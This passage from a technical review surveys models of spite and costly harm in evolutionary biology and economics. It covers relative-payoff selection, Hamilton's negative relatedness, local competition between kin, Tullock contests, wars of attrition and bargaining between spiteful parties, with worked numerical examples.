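A single outside market restores most of the profit. The effect depends on how much weight observers give the outsiders, which can differ from their number. Ireland points out that a firm's own past profits can also serve as a comparison. If managers remember earning 900 before the price war, a rival's 800 will look less impressive.

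The same reasoning applies to how owners pay their managers. A firm may profit from paying its manager for sales as well as for profit, because rivals produce less when they face an aggressive manager. If two firms in the market above each choose the best bonus given the other's choice, each pays 18 per unit sold, makes 36 units and earns 648. If selection on relative profit determines the bonus instead, and the firms compare themselves only with each other, the bonus rises to 45 and profit falls to zero. Outside firms weaken this effect too, but in any finite population the stable bonus is larger than the one owners would choose.

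Firms may also be unwilling to copy one that is losing money. Suppose a mutant loses 1, its rival loses 10, and two firms elsewhere earn 2 each. The others average −2, so the mutant formally does better, but the profitable firms have little reason to copy it. Ireland therefore considers a version in which only mutants that at least break even can spread. Firms whose fixed costs would otherwise have led them to make losses then stop expanding when profit reaches zero. This restriction seems sensible for imitation among firms. It matters less where competitors have no alternatives elsewhere and the one that does least badly takes over.

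### Selection between pairs

Indiscriminate harm can succeed even in a very large population, where an individual can harm only a tiny fraction of its competitors, if reproduction depends on the results of individual encounters. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, modeled an infinite population whose members meet in random pairs. After each meeting, the member with the lower score may switch to the other's type, and a larger difference in scores makes the switch more likely.

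In the standard model, an individual's score is the average payoff that its type earns across the whole population. At the opposite extreme, the score is what the individual earned in that one encounter. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, mixes the two:

score = (1 − α) × average payoff of the type + α × payoff in this encounter.

Morgan and Steiglitz show that the population then evolves as it would in the standard model if each individual's payoff were

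own payoff − α × opponent's payoff.

This makes α a measure of spite. In the Prisoner's Delight, a spiteful mutant among social players earns 3 and its partner earns 1, so the mutant's relative payoff is 3 − α. Two social players earn 4 each, so each has a relative payoff of 4 − 4α. The mutant spreads when α is above one third.

In a small population, a behavior that lowers the actor's payoff by c and a competitor's by h spreads when 1/(N − 1) is larger than c/h. The previous section gave the same threshold for negative assortment. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, describes a model by Hilbe in which an infinite population interacts and reproduces in random groups of N. The result is the same as setting α to 1/(N − 1). The relevant number is therefore how many individuals compete directly with each other, which may be much smaller than the population.

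Morgan and Steiglitz applied their model to the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource worth V. Two doves share it equally, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks fight, which costs them C between them. When C is larger than V, the stable proportion of hawks is

(V/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α),

up to a maximum of 1. The researchers simulated 1,000 animals with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6. The number of hawks settled at 667 when α was 0, at 815 when it was 0.1, and at all 1,000 when it was 0.2 or 0.4. In the first case, the animals gained about 0.07 per encounter on average. In a population of hawks, they lose 0.1.

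Doves disappear because a hawk always outscores a dove when the two meet, even when hawks are so common that doves earn more on average. Schaffer had found a similar tendency in finite populations, where, Neill reports, the stable strategy plays hawk more often when the population is smaller. With the payoffs above and α set to 1/(N − 1), hawks take over completely in populations of six or fewer.

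The model doesn't explain where α comes from. Morgan and Steiglitz expect it to be small in nature, because an animal's reproduction usually depends on more than one encounter. Karev let populations with different degrees of spite compete. The degree of spite fell to zero in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection had a payoff of 1, but rose to its maximum in one where that payoff was −2.

This is weak evidence that selection favors spitefulness when times are hard, because the result follows from how the model counts payoffs. Once nearly everyone defects, an individual's score is (1 − α) times the payoff from mutual defection. If that payoff is negative, a larger α makes the score less negative because more of the opponent's loss counts in the individual's favor, even though the individual loses just as much.

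### The dispute over the name

Morgan and Steiglitz call the hawks' behavior spite in Hamilton's sense, since it can lower their average payoff. But the hawks convert the doves they meet into hawks, so they leave more copies of themselves. Whether this counts as spite depends on whether it is judged by payoff or fitness. Biologists have had the same disagreement about small populations since 1970.

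In Hamilton's version, the actor's relatedness to a random other member is −1/(N − 1), because the population average includes the actor, which is identical to itself. If the actor pays 1 to harm someone by h, Hamilton's rule becomes

−1 + h/(N − 1) > 0,

which is again h > N − 1. The actor seems to pay a cost and recover it through negative relatedness, and this is the pattern that defines spite. Several later models of small populations adopted the same interpretation.

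The best-known application was to oversized territories. Jared Verner proposed in 1977 that animals might hold such "super-territories", and Knowlton and Parker, who modeled the idea in 1979, called the behavior indiscriminate spite. In the version that Patel and colleagues reanalyzed, each unit of territory reduces its owner's production of young by a fraction a, and the stable territory size is

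1/(aN).

At this size, the owner gives up 1/N of the young it could have produced, which is a tenth in a population of 10 and a hundredth in a population of 100.

Patel and colleagues get the same territory size but account for it differently. They object that Hamilton's calculation leaves out part of what the actor gains. Suppose now that the harm in the group of five destroys young directly. The actor gives up one surviving offspring to deprive a victim of ten, which leaves eleven places vacant. Each of the five families has an equal chance of filling each place, so every family gets 2.2 of them on average. The actor therefore has a net gain of 1.2 offspring, the victim a net loss of 7.8, and each of the three bystanders a gain of 2.2.

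Hamilton's method gives a cost of 1 and a benefit of 10/4, or 2.5, through negative relatedness. The method of Patel and colleagues gives a direct gain of 1.2 and no effect through relatedness, which is zero for random victims, so the harm counts as selfish. The totals, 1.5 and 1.2, differ only in scale. In a group of 21, each family would get about 0.52 vacant places, so the actor would lose on balance and selection would act against the harm.

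In the territory model, the animals live in separate groups and some of the young stay at home. This makes neighbors relatives, which favors taking less territory, but it also makes young from the same group compete with each other. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so the stable territory size is the same whatever fraction of the young leaves.

Krupp, in a 2013 article that Patel and colleagues discuss, proposed classifying acts by their immediate effects alone. By that standard, a super-territory is spiteful because it harms the neighbors and leaves the owner with fewer young, regardless of any later benefit to the owner's family. Patel and colleagues reply that this method groups together acts that evolve for different reasons. Classifying acts by their total effects seems more useful for explaining why a trait spreads, and it matches the definition of fitness that biologists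 use for helping. Krupp's version is closer to what an observer can see at the time, which is roughly what this report means by costly harm.

The predicted behavior is the same whether it is called spiteful or selfish. Both calculations give the same threshold, territory size and loss to the victims. But the label affects what a biologist should look for. If an act is spiteful, the actor must be able to direct it at less related individuals, and relatives must benefit. If it is selfish, the actor does not need to recognize relatives, and the harm should decline as the number of direct competitors rises. Male fig wasps, which fight over females inside a fig, fight more when there are fewer males, so Patel and colleagues think extreme selfishness is the better description unless the wasps turn out to spare their kin.

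Hamilton doubted that anyone would see much of this harm in very small populations, because they tend to die out. Patel and colleagues expect to find it instead where members of a larger population compete in small groups.

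## Models of local competition between relatives

If young animals settle near their birthplace, their neighbors will include many relatives. In 1964, Hamilton expected animals in such "viscous" populations to evolve to help each other, even if they couldn't tell relatives from strangers. By the same reasoning, they should avoid harming each other.

Neighbors also compete with each other. A mother who helps her sister raise an extra daughter gains a niece. But if the niece stays and takes one of a fixed number of breeding places, someone else born nearby loses it, perhaps another niece or the helper's own daughter.

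### Taylor's cancellation

Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out the balance between these two effects. The model has a very large population divided into groups of N breeding females. In its simplest version, they reproduce asexually, so daughters are genetically identical to their mothers. A helper gives up c offspring to provide a total of b extra offspring, divided equally among all N females, including herself. The mothers then die. Each daughter stays with probability s or moves to a distant group, and the daughters in each group compete for its N breeding places.

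Let R be a female's relatedness to a random offspring born in her group, including her own. Helping costs her c daughters, with relatedness 1, and adds b offspring, with relatedness R. The b − c extra offspring then crowd others out. Each stays with probability s, and the competitor it displaces comes from the same group with probability s. Help therefore spreads if

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R > 0.

R also depends on s. Two random offspring have the same mother with probability 1/N. If they have different mothers, they are related only if both mothers stayed at home, which has probability s². So

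R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N)s²R.

Combining the two equations eliminates both s and R, and leaves

b/N > c.

The left side is the helper's own share of the benefit, so helping spreads only if she gets back more than she gives up, as it would among strangers.

Suppose a female in a group of five gives up 1 offspring to provide 4.5 for the group. If half the daughters stay, relatedness (R) is 0.25 and the benefit is worth 4.5 × 0.25, or about 1.13. This is more than the 1 she gives up, but extra competition takes away 0.22, so the trait dies out. If 90 percent stay, R rises to 0.57 and the benefit to 2.56, but the loss from competition rises to 1.61, so the trait still dies out. If she provides 5 offspring instead of 4.5, the benefit exactly equals the two losses combined, however many daughters stay.

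The cancellation occurs because a neighbor's extra offspring has an average relatedness of s²R to the helper, and so does the individual it displaces. Likewise, killing a neighbor's offspring removes an individual with an average relatedness of s²R to the actor and makes room for another with the same average, so selection acts against the harm if it reduces the actor's own fitness. Similarly, *Sex-biased demography modulates male harm across the genome* reports that limiting dispersal alone did not change the potential for males to harm females.

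### The same cancellation in territories

The territory model that Patel and colleagues reanalyzed has a finite population, so some harm remains. Its stable territory size is 1/(aN), where a is the fraction of young lost per unit of territory and N here is the total number of animals across all groups. With a = 0.05 and five groups of four, N is 20 and the stable size is 1 unit. With five groups of two, N is 10 and the stable size is 2 units.

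For the population of 20, the table shows why the share of young that disperse makes no difference. It gives the effects of claiming a territory slightly larger than the stable size, in surviving offspring per extra unit of territory, calculated from the equations of Patel and colleagues.

| Young that disperse | Owner's net gain | Neighbors' total loss | Relatedness to neighbors | Loss through relatives |
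|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| One in ten | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

When more young stay at home, the owner's offspring get more of the places that the neighbors' offspring lose, but the neighbors are also closer relatives. The last column always equals the owner's net gain.

Because N is the size of the whole population, splitting a large population into small family groups doesn't enlarge territories. A thousand animals in groups of four would each claim 0.02 units, the same as if they all mixed freely. Patel and colleagues expect extreme selfishness in small groups with local competition. Young staying at home doesn't seem to be enough to produce this, but groups of unrelated animals competing for the same local places would be.

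### Measuring relatedness against competitors

The biologist David Queller included the effect of competition in the definition of relatedness. He measured relatedness relative to the set of individuals an animal competes with, its "economic neighborhood". If all competition is among neighbors, relatedness to an average neighbor is zero, however many genes they share, so indiscriminate help has no advantage. Neighbors who are less genetically similar to the actor than average have negative relatedness.

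Gardner and West, in *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), applied this idea to harm. Let a be the share of competition that is local (a different quantity from the a in the territory model), and let k be the share of the group that consists of the actor and its clones. The actor's average similarity to its competitors is then ak. Nonkin have a similarity of zero, so their relatedness to the actor is

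R = −ak/(1 − ak).

The formula also appears in Gardner's thesis, *Developments in the theory of social evolution* (2004), which includes the article as a chapter. If all competition is global, R is zero and spite can't spread. If half the group is kin, R is −1/3 when half of competition is local and −1 when all competition is local. When R is −1, selection favors any spiteful act that harms the victim more than the actor.

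More kin in the group makes relatedness to victims (R) more negative, but it also leaves fewer victims. Suppose a bacterium releases a toxin to which its clones are immune, and half of competition is local. Selection favors releasing the toxin only if the bacterium loses less fitness, per unit of damage the toxin would do if nobody were immune, than the absolute value of R times the proportion of nonkin in the group.

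| Kin in the group | Relatedness to nonkin | Share of nonkin | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.05 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 50% | −0.33 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 90% | −0.82 | 10% | 0.08 |

This is why Gardner and West predict that spite will be greatest at intermediate levels of kinship, though the exact level depends on how much competition is local. Under these assumptions, the peak is at 59 percent kin when half of competition is local and at 76 percent when nine tenths is. When all competition is local, the value of spite keeps rising until almost no nonkin are left.

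Local competition disfavors altruism and favors spite. An altruist does worse than the rest of its group but makes the group more productive, which is an advantage only if the group can outcompete other groups. Spite makes the group less productive, but this matters less when the actor's rivals all belong to the group. Gardner and West conclude that Hamilton was right to restrict spite to tiny populations, provided "population" means the individuals who compete with each other.

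They also point out that earlier models of spite often assumed local competition without emphasizing it. One concerned *Wolbachia*, bacteria that insects inherit from their mothers. Infected males sterilize the uninfected females they mate with, which leaves more room for the young of infected females. In the model, all competition for that room took place within the group.

An act can have a negative R in this formula without being spiteful, because k includes the actor. If the actor has no kin in a group of ten, k is 0.1, and fully local competition makes R equal to −1/9. This is the −1/(N − 1) from the previous section, and under the later accounting of Patel and colleagues, the harm would be selfish.

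These early models also assumed that the spiteful type is very rare in the whole population. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, dropped that assumption before testing the theory on bacteria. In their model, each group starts from two randomly chosen cells, and local competition matters most while spite is still rare. Suppose making a toxin reduces a producer's growth by 1 percent and exposure reduces a sensitive cell's growth by 10 percent. When 1 percent of all cells are producers, their fitness is about 4.5 percent above average if competition is local and 0.9 percent below average if it is global. Once more than 10 percent are producers, they spread even under global competition, and above 55 percent they do better under global competition than under local.

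### Attacks on newcomers

Small groups and low migration favor the attacks on newcomers in the model of Lehmann and colleagues, and they also affect whether the attacks count as selfish or spiteful. If the attacks cost a family C and its victims D, the family's own fitness changes by

−C + (1 − m)²(C + D)/N,

where m is the probability of migrating and N the number of adults in a group. The second term is the family's share of the vacated places. The attacks are selfish when this total is positive, and spiteful when they spread even though it is negative. The table extends the earlier example, with a cost of 0.15 per unit of damage, to other group sizes.

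| Adults per group | Selfish | Spiteful | Trait disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 49% migration | 49–52% | Above 52% |
| 5 | Below 19% | 19–35% | Above 35% |
| 20 | Never | Below 13% | Above 13% |

At this cost, attacks are never selfish in groups of eight or more, because each family's share of the vacated places is too small. The model probably overstates how easily harm evolves at very low migration, because it keeps the damage constant even when there are hardly any immigrants to attack.

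If the juveniles instead attack everyone except their siblings, the trait spreads only when C/D is below (1 − m)²/N, and it is selfish wherever it spreads. In groups of five, the migration limit drops from 35 to 13 percent because the attackers now hurt families related to their own.

That classification treats a parent's whole brood as the actor. Lehmann and colleagues note that wasp soldiers and toxin-producing bacteria also attack all other lineages, so their attacks would count as selfish too. If the actor is instead a single soldier larva, which has no offspring of its own, the same attack looks like spite.

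Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, asked what happens if animals can also tell who is about to leave, for example by whether they have wings. Spite evolved most easily when the actor and victim were both staying and a signal identified the victim as nonkin. If the actor is leaving, the places it gives up go to strangers in the group it would have joined. The victim's death likewise benefits strangers if the victim is the one leaving.

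An actor with enough kin nearby can even evolve to harm itself more than it harms others. The model assumed that each group had ten breeders, that 10 percent of migrants died, and that the actor's loss rose with the square of the harm it inflicted. Solving its equations shows that such extreme spite requires fewer than about 2.5 percent of the young to disperse. Krupp and Maciejewski expect the necessary conditions to be rare.

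### What undoes the cancellation

Taylor's result holds for indiscriminate help between breeding females in groups of fixed size, whose members all disperse at the same rate and die after breeding once. Changing these assumptions can lead selection to favor either help or harm.

- **Timing.** Taylor found that help evolves more easily among offspring about to disperse, because they will soon stop competing with each other. If each female has ten such offspring, a helper needs to get back only a tenth of what it gives.
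- **Knowing who will leave.** In an example from Krupp and Maciejewski, the actor has a genetic similarity of 0.8 to both the recipient and its neighbors. If the recipient will move to a group of strangers, selection favors help that costs up to four times the benefit. If the recipient will stay, selection favors no sacrifice at all.
- **Room to grow.** *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists models in which altruism spreads because groups can expand or colonize empty sites. This should also weaken selection for harm, since a death is less valuable when there are vacant places anyway.
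- **Who travels, and with whom.** The same article lists models in which relatives disperse together, the sexes disperse at different rates, or altruists disperse less than cheats. All of these can favor altruism.
- **Longer lives.** In the study of males that harm females, letting adults survive from one generation to the next selected for less harm. Survival raised relatedness within groups without making competition between relatives more intense.
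- **Age.** *The evolution of menopause in cetaceans and humans* considers species in which males stay at home and females disperse. A young female then lives among few relatives, and selection may favor harming others to reduce competition for breeding places. As she ages, her relatedness to the group rises and helping becomes more worthwhile.

Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, argue that even without these changes, the two effects do not exactly cancel in the island model, the standard model of groups linked by migration.

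### Spite at the edge of an expanding population

A population spreading into empty territory is a special case, because a few individuals at the edge start each new settlement. Chance can therefore leave a single type at the front, even one that loses to others in direct competition. In *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013) calculated what happens once a single type occupies the front.

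Suppose the population expands along a line, such as a coast, and spiteful individuals happen to take over the front. Let c be the cost of spite and h the harm each individual receives from its neighbors, both as fractions of normal growth. The front then advances at a speed proportional to √(1 − h − c). Harmless individuals behind it replace spiteful ones at a speed proportional to √c. The spiteful type stays ahead if

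c < (1 − h)/2.

With h = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the spiteful front advances at 63 percent of the speed of a harmless one, and the harmless individuals behind it at only 45 percent. Because they cannot overtake the front, the spiteful type spreads even though selection acted against it from the start.

When a population expands in two dimensions, harmless individuals can occupy the front on either side of a spiteful section. They advance faster and spread sideways until they cut it off. Van Dyken and colleagues therefore conclude that selection acts against spite in such expansions.

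Experiments with yeast did not test spite directly, but they showed the same process with helpful behavior. Some cells used resources to make an enzyme that digests sugar outside the cell, where other cells could use the sugar too. In shaken liquid, these cells lost to cells that didn't make the enzyme. In colonies spreading over a plate, the enzyme-producing cells formed separate sectors, grew outward faster and overtook their neighbors.

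## Models of contests in which rivals spend more than the prize is worth

A company can harm its competitors without destroying anything. If only one company can get a license, each one that spends more on lobbying makes the others less likely to win. The economist Gordon Tullock published a model of such rivalry in 1980. In a Tullock contest, n rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each spends an amount x that it can't get back, and wins with probability

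xʳ / (the sum of xʳ over all n rivals).

The exponent r sets how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. It is a different quantity from relatedness, which is also written r. When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle, and someone who buys twice as many tickets as their only rival wins two times out of three. Someone who spends twice as much wins 74 percent of the time when r is 1.5, and 59 percent when r is 0.5.

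Suppose everyone spends x. One more unit of spending raises a contestant's chance of winning by r(n − 1)/(n²x). A contestant that cares only about its own payoff keeps spending until this extra chance, multiplied by V, is worth exactly the unit it costs. Nash spending is therefore

x = rV(n − 1)/n² each.

Schaffer's condition for a finite-population ESS compares a contestant's payoff with the average of its rivals'. Any chance of winning that the contestant gains, the other n − 1 lose, so their average payoff falls by 1/(n − 1) of what the contestant gains. This makes an extra chance of winning worth n/(n − 1) times as much as before, and raises spending by the same factor:

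x = rV/n each.

Total spending at the ESS is rV, regardless of the number of contestants. When r is above 1, this exceeds the value of the prize, V. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) attributes this overdissipation to spite.

With two rivals, a prize of 100 and r = 1, each rival spends 25 in the Nash equilibrium and expects to gain 25. If one raises its spending to 50, its expected gain falls to 16.7, but its rival's falls further, to 8.3. At the ESS, both spend 50 and expect to gain nothing. If one then cuts its spending to 40, it expects to gain 4.4, which is less than its rival's 5.6.

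When r is 1.5, each rival spends 75 at the ESS. Together they spend 150 on a prize worth 100, so each loses 25 on average. Either could avoid the loss by spending nothing, but the other would then spend 75, win 100 and finish 25 ahead.

Dropping out gives a contestant an advantage over those who remain if they make a loss. They share the prize among n − 1 instead of n, so each expects V/(n − 1) − rV/n. This is negative when r is greater than n/(n − 1), so the ESS exists only for r up to that limit. The limit is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten.

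| Rivals | r | Total Nash spending | Total ESS spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 75 | 150 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 99 | 110 |

Large overspending therefore requires both few rivals and a high r. With ten rivals, contestants at the ESS spend only about a ninth more than self-interested contestants would.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that contestants can overspend when they overestimate how much their effort affects the result, so overspending doesn't prove that they care about relative payoff. More overconfidence raises effort only up to a point that depends on the number of players, and lowers it beyond that point.

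### Where the prize comes from

Leininger, one of the economists behind the overdissipation result, later argued in *Is it really Overdissipation?* (2019) that it rests on the wrong measure of the prize. The paper considers a "transfer contest", in which the losers pay for the winner's prize in equal shares. An example is a trade policy that enriches one group at the expense of others, whether or not they lobbied against it. With n contestants, the winner gains V and each loser pays V/(n − 1), so the difference between winning and losing is nV/(n − 1).

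This is the same factor by which ESS spending exceeds Nash spending, so contestants who care only about their own payoff spend as much in a transfer contest as the ESS predicts for an ordinary one. With two rivals and a prize of 100, the difference between winning and losing is 200. If r is 1.5, each contestant spends 75 and has an expected loss of 75, but one that spent nothing would lose 100 for certain. Their total spending of 150 is more than the prize but less than the 200 at stake. Leininger shows that total ESS spending never exceeds the difference between winning and losing, and argues that this is the right comparison for contests in nature, where resources are finite and whatever the winner takes is lost to the others.

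The mathematical equivalence is exact, but the argument about nature applies better to fitness than to payoff. If two animals fight over a fruit that neither had before, the loser loses only the energy it used in fighting. Its expected number of offspring may still fall, because the winner's young now have an advantage in competing for a fixed number of places.

The contest is no less wasteful under Leininger's interpretation. In a transfer contest, the prize only moves from one rival to the other, so together they lose all 150 that they spend, compared with 50 when the prize comes from outside.

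### Whether anyone would copy a loser

The ESS describes where selection would settle, but not how it gets there. Among people or firms, the most likely process is imitation, which Sano (2006) modeled in *Imitative learning in Tullock contests*. Like the firms in Vega Redondo's model, contestants copy whoever did best and occasionally experiment. For simplicity, the model splits the prize among contestants in proportion to their chances of winning instead of giving it all to one winner.

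If experiments are rare, contestants in the long run almost always spend rV/n, the same amount as at the ESS. Imitation produces this result for any r up to n, well beyond the range in which the ESS exists. With ten contestants and r = 10, each would spend the full value of the prize and receive a tenth of it.

Sano finds it implausible that contestants would copy the most successful one even when it lost money, since everyone knows that spending nothing costs nothing. In a second version of the model, contestants copy the best performer only if it at least broke even, and otherwise spend nothing. When r is 1 or less, the result is the same as in the first version. When r is above 1, in the long run either the contestants' combined spending exactly equals the value of the prize or nobody spends anything.

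In the example with two rivals and r = 1.5, neither full spending nor inactivity is permanent. Suppose both rivals spend 50 and break even. If one tries 55, it loses 1.4 and the other loses 3.6. Neither result is worth copying, so both may drop out. If one then tries 50, it wins the whole prize, and the other copies it. Sano thinks people are more likely to experiment when nobody is competing for the prize, which would make full spending the usual outcome. A large entry fee could discourage enough experimenting to make inactivity the usual outcome.

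This objection is good when contestants choose their actions and can leave without losing anything. Like Ireland's break-even rule for firms, it is weaker when whoever loses least replaces the others.

### Uncertain and costly entry

In the basic model, contestants overspend only when r is above 1. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, found that overspending no longer requires r to be above 1 when entering the contest has its own cost.

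One model assumes that each of n potential rivals takes part with a fixed probability, like job applicants who don't know how many others will be interviewed. Effort under the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is still n/(n − 1) times Nash equilibrium effort, as it is when all n rivals are certain to take part. Total effort exceeds the prize only if participation is likely enough and r, which measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning, is above 1.

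They then let selection act on the probability of entering as well as on effort. Entering also harms rivals, since each extra entrant lowers everyone else's chances. At the ESS, contestants enter at least as often as in the Nash equilibrium and spend more in total. The table gives results for three potential rivals, a prize of 100 and r = 0.75, calculated from Gu and colleagues' equations. Total spending includes entry costs.

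| Entry cost | Chance of entering, Nash | Total spending, Nash | Chance of entering, ESS | Total spending, ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 65 | 100% | 90 |
| 10 | 100% | 80 | 100% | 105 |
| 25 | 79% | 99 | 100% | 150 |
| 50 | 44% | 82 | 56% | 122 |
| 75 | 20% | 48 | 25% | 67 |

Under the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), total spending exceeds the prize of 100 when the entry fee is between about 8 and 61. At a fee of 25, all three rivals enter and spend another 25 each on effort, so each spends 50 for an average return of 33. Self-interested contestants would stay out often enough to break even. For every value of r that Gu and colleagues consider, some range of entry fees leads rivals to spend more in total than the prize is worth. A moderate fee can therefore increase the waste, although a high enough one reduces it.

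### Wars of attrition

Animals often settle a dispute by displaying at each other until one gives up. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) analyzed contests in which the animal willing to continue longer wins a prize worth V. Biologists now call this a war of attrition. The contest uses up both animals' time but ends when the loser gives up, so the winner spends only as much time as the loser.

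No fixed waiting time is stable. If everyone waits for a time that reduces fitness by less than the prize's value, V, a mutant that waits slightly longer wins every contest and does better. If the wait reduces fitness by more than half of V, the average payoff is negative, and a mutant that leaves immediately does better. Every waiting time meets at least one of these conditions, so waiting times have to vary.

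For a mixture of waiting times to be stable, an animal must do equally well whenever it leaves. Suppose it has waited for some time and its opponent is still there. Waiting a little longer costs a small amount d. This is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the opponent leaves in that interval is at least d/V. If the chance were higher, it would pay to wait longer, and if it were lower, it would pay to leave sooner. The chance must therefore stay at exactly d/V however long the contest has lasted. This gives an exponential distribution, in which the probability of waiting beyond cost x is

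e^(−x/V).

On average, an animal is prepared to spend V, the value of the prize. But a contest ends when the less persistent animal leaves, so each spends an average of only V/2. Each animal wins half the time, so its expected gain is zero. In about one contest in seven, even the winner spends more than the prize is worth.

Maynard Smith explains that V, the value of the prize, is the difference between winning and losing. If two birds dispute a territory, the loser can usually breed somewhere worse, so V is only what the better territory adds. The birds waste only this difference, so an expected gain of zero does not imply that animals use up all their food in fighting for it.

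The model also predicts that an animal won't reveal how long it intends to stay, because an opponent could use the information. Maynard Smith cites a study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied greatly in length and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

Animals can avoid the waste by following a convention, such as one in which the first to arrive always stays and the second always leaves. A newcomer that ignored the rule would face an owner prepared to hold out for longer than the prize is worth, so the rule is stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. Each animal gains half the prize's value (V/2) on average instead of nothing.

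### All-pay auctions and small populations

Maynard Smith assumed a very large population. The effect of a small population is easier to see in a simpler contest, the all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their own bid and the highest bidder always wins. This auction is a Tullock contest with infinite r.

Any predictable bid would lose to a slightly higher one, so bidders again have to vary their bids. In the Nash equilibrium with two bidders and a prize of 100, each bid from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each bidder spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100.

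Ireland calculated the ESS for N contestants who compare results with each other, whether they all bid in one auction or compete in separate groups. Average total spending in each auction is

NV/(N − 1).

If there are only two contestants, they bid anything from 0 to 200 and together spend 200 on average. A contestant who bids 150 loses money even after winning. But that contestant and the rival both lose 75 on average, so the high bidder doesn't fall behind.

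Ruling out bids that are certain to lose money doesn't reduce spending. When Ireland excluded bids above the prize's value of 100, two contestants would both bid exactly 100 every time and still spend 200 between them. Spending does fall when contestants compare themselves with people outside their own auction, as it did for firms. If 100 contestants compete in 50 separate pairs, average spending per auction falls to 101.

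A small population should increase spending more in wars of attrition than in all-pay auctions. A contestant that bids more in an auction improves its chances without raising anyone else's costs. In a war of attrition, staying longer raises the opponent's costs as much as the animal's own. Applying Schaffer's condition to Maynard Smith's payoffs, for N animals that fight in pairs, gives an exponential distribution of persistence times with a mean of NV/(N − 2) instead of V. The table compares the two contestants' average combined spending for a prize of 100.

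| Population | All-pay auction | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | No stable strategy |
| 4 | 133 | 200 |
| 10 | 111 | 125 |
| 100 | 101 | 102 |

In a population of only two animals, waiting harms both equally, so neither falls behind by staying, but an animal that leaves gives the other the prize. If all that matters is being ahead, neither ever has a reason to leave.

In *Evolutionary dynamics of biological auctions*, Chatterjee, Reiter and Nowak (2012) also found higher average bids in wars of attrition than in all-pay auctions. The winner's average cost was similar, though, because the winner of a war of attrition pays only the loser's bid. Average bids fell in both contests as the number of participants rose.

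In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007) found that laboratory participants bid more than predicted in all-pay auctions but less than predicted in wars of attrition. A concern for relative payoff should have raised bids in both, so it can't fully explain the results.

### Contestants with spiteful preferences

In the models so far, selection on relative payoff makes contestants behave as if they wanted their rivals to do badly. In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) study contestants who actually want this, without asking how the preference arose.

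Two contestants each try to maximize

own payoff − s × the other's payoff,

where s measures the strength of the spiteful preference. A contestant can't change what its rival spends, only the rival's chance of winning. Since one side's chance is the other's risk, disliking the rival's success has the same effect as valuing the prize at (1 + s)V. When r is 1 and both have the same costs, each spends (1 + s)V/4. Their chances stay equal, so the extra spending gains them nothing, and each has a material payoff of

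(1 − s)V/4.

With a prize of 100, each contestant's expected profit is 25 when s, the weight placed on the rival's loss relative to one's own gain, is 0. It falls to 12.5 when s is 0.5 and to zero when s is 1, where each contestant spends 50, as at the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). If s is greater than 1, both lose money on average.

Milchtaich and Zahojay prove that when one contestant has higher costs than the other, mutual spite raises both sides' spending and lowers their combined payoff. Neither side benefits, because each already spends at least as much as is in its own interest, and any increase by its rival hurts it. Mutual spite is still harmful when contestants don't know which of two politicians will decide and have to lobby both.

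Milchtaich and Zahojay point out that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a little mutual spite can leave both better off under some conditions.

Suppose only one contestant is spiteful, with s equal to 1 for that contestant and 0 for the other. If the prize is 100 and each chooses its best spending given the other's, the spiteful contestant spends 44 and the selfish one 22. Their expected payoffs are 22 and 11, compared with 25 each if neither were spiteful. The spiteful preference therefore lowers its owner's payoff by about 3 and its rival's by about 14. Selection on absolute payoff would remove the preference, but it would spread if these two competed only with each other for places in the next generation.

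## Models of bargaining between spiteful parties

The contestants in the previous section could not make a deal. Two rivals who each spend 50 competing for a prize of 100 would both do better to split it and spend nothing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states so often fail to make such deals. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would gain by agreeing in advance to the division they expect it to produce.

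Suppose two sides are bargaining over $100. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range, which is $40 wide, equal to the combined cost of the fight.

### How spite narrows the range

In Fearon's model, each party cares only about its own payoff. To see what spite changes, suppose two parties, A and B, are dividing a pie of size 1. If they fight, A wins the pie with probability *p*, and each party loses *c*. Each party values an outcome at its own payoff minus *a* times the other's, where *a* is 0 for a selfish party and increases with spite.

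A deal that gives A a share x is worth this much to A:

x − a(1 − x).

In a fight, A expects p − c and B expects 1 − p − c, so A values fighting at

p − c − a(1 − p − c).

A prefers the deal if the first quantity is larger, which simplifies to

x > p − c(1 − a)/(1 + a).

By the same steps, B prefers the deal if x is below p + c(1 − a)/(1 + a). The width of the range between these limits is

2c(1 − a)/(1 + a).

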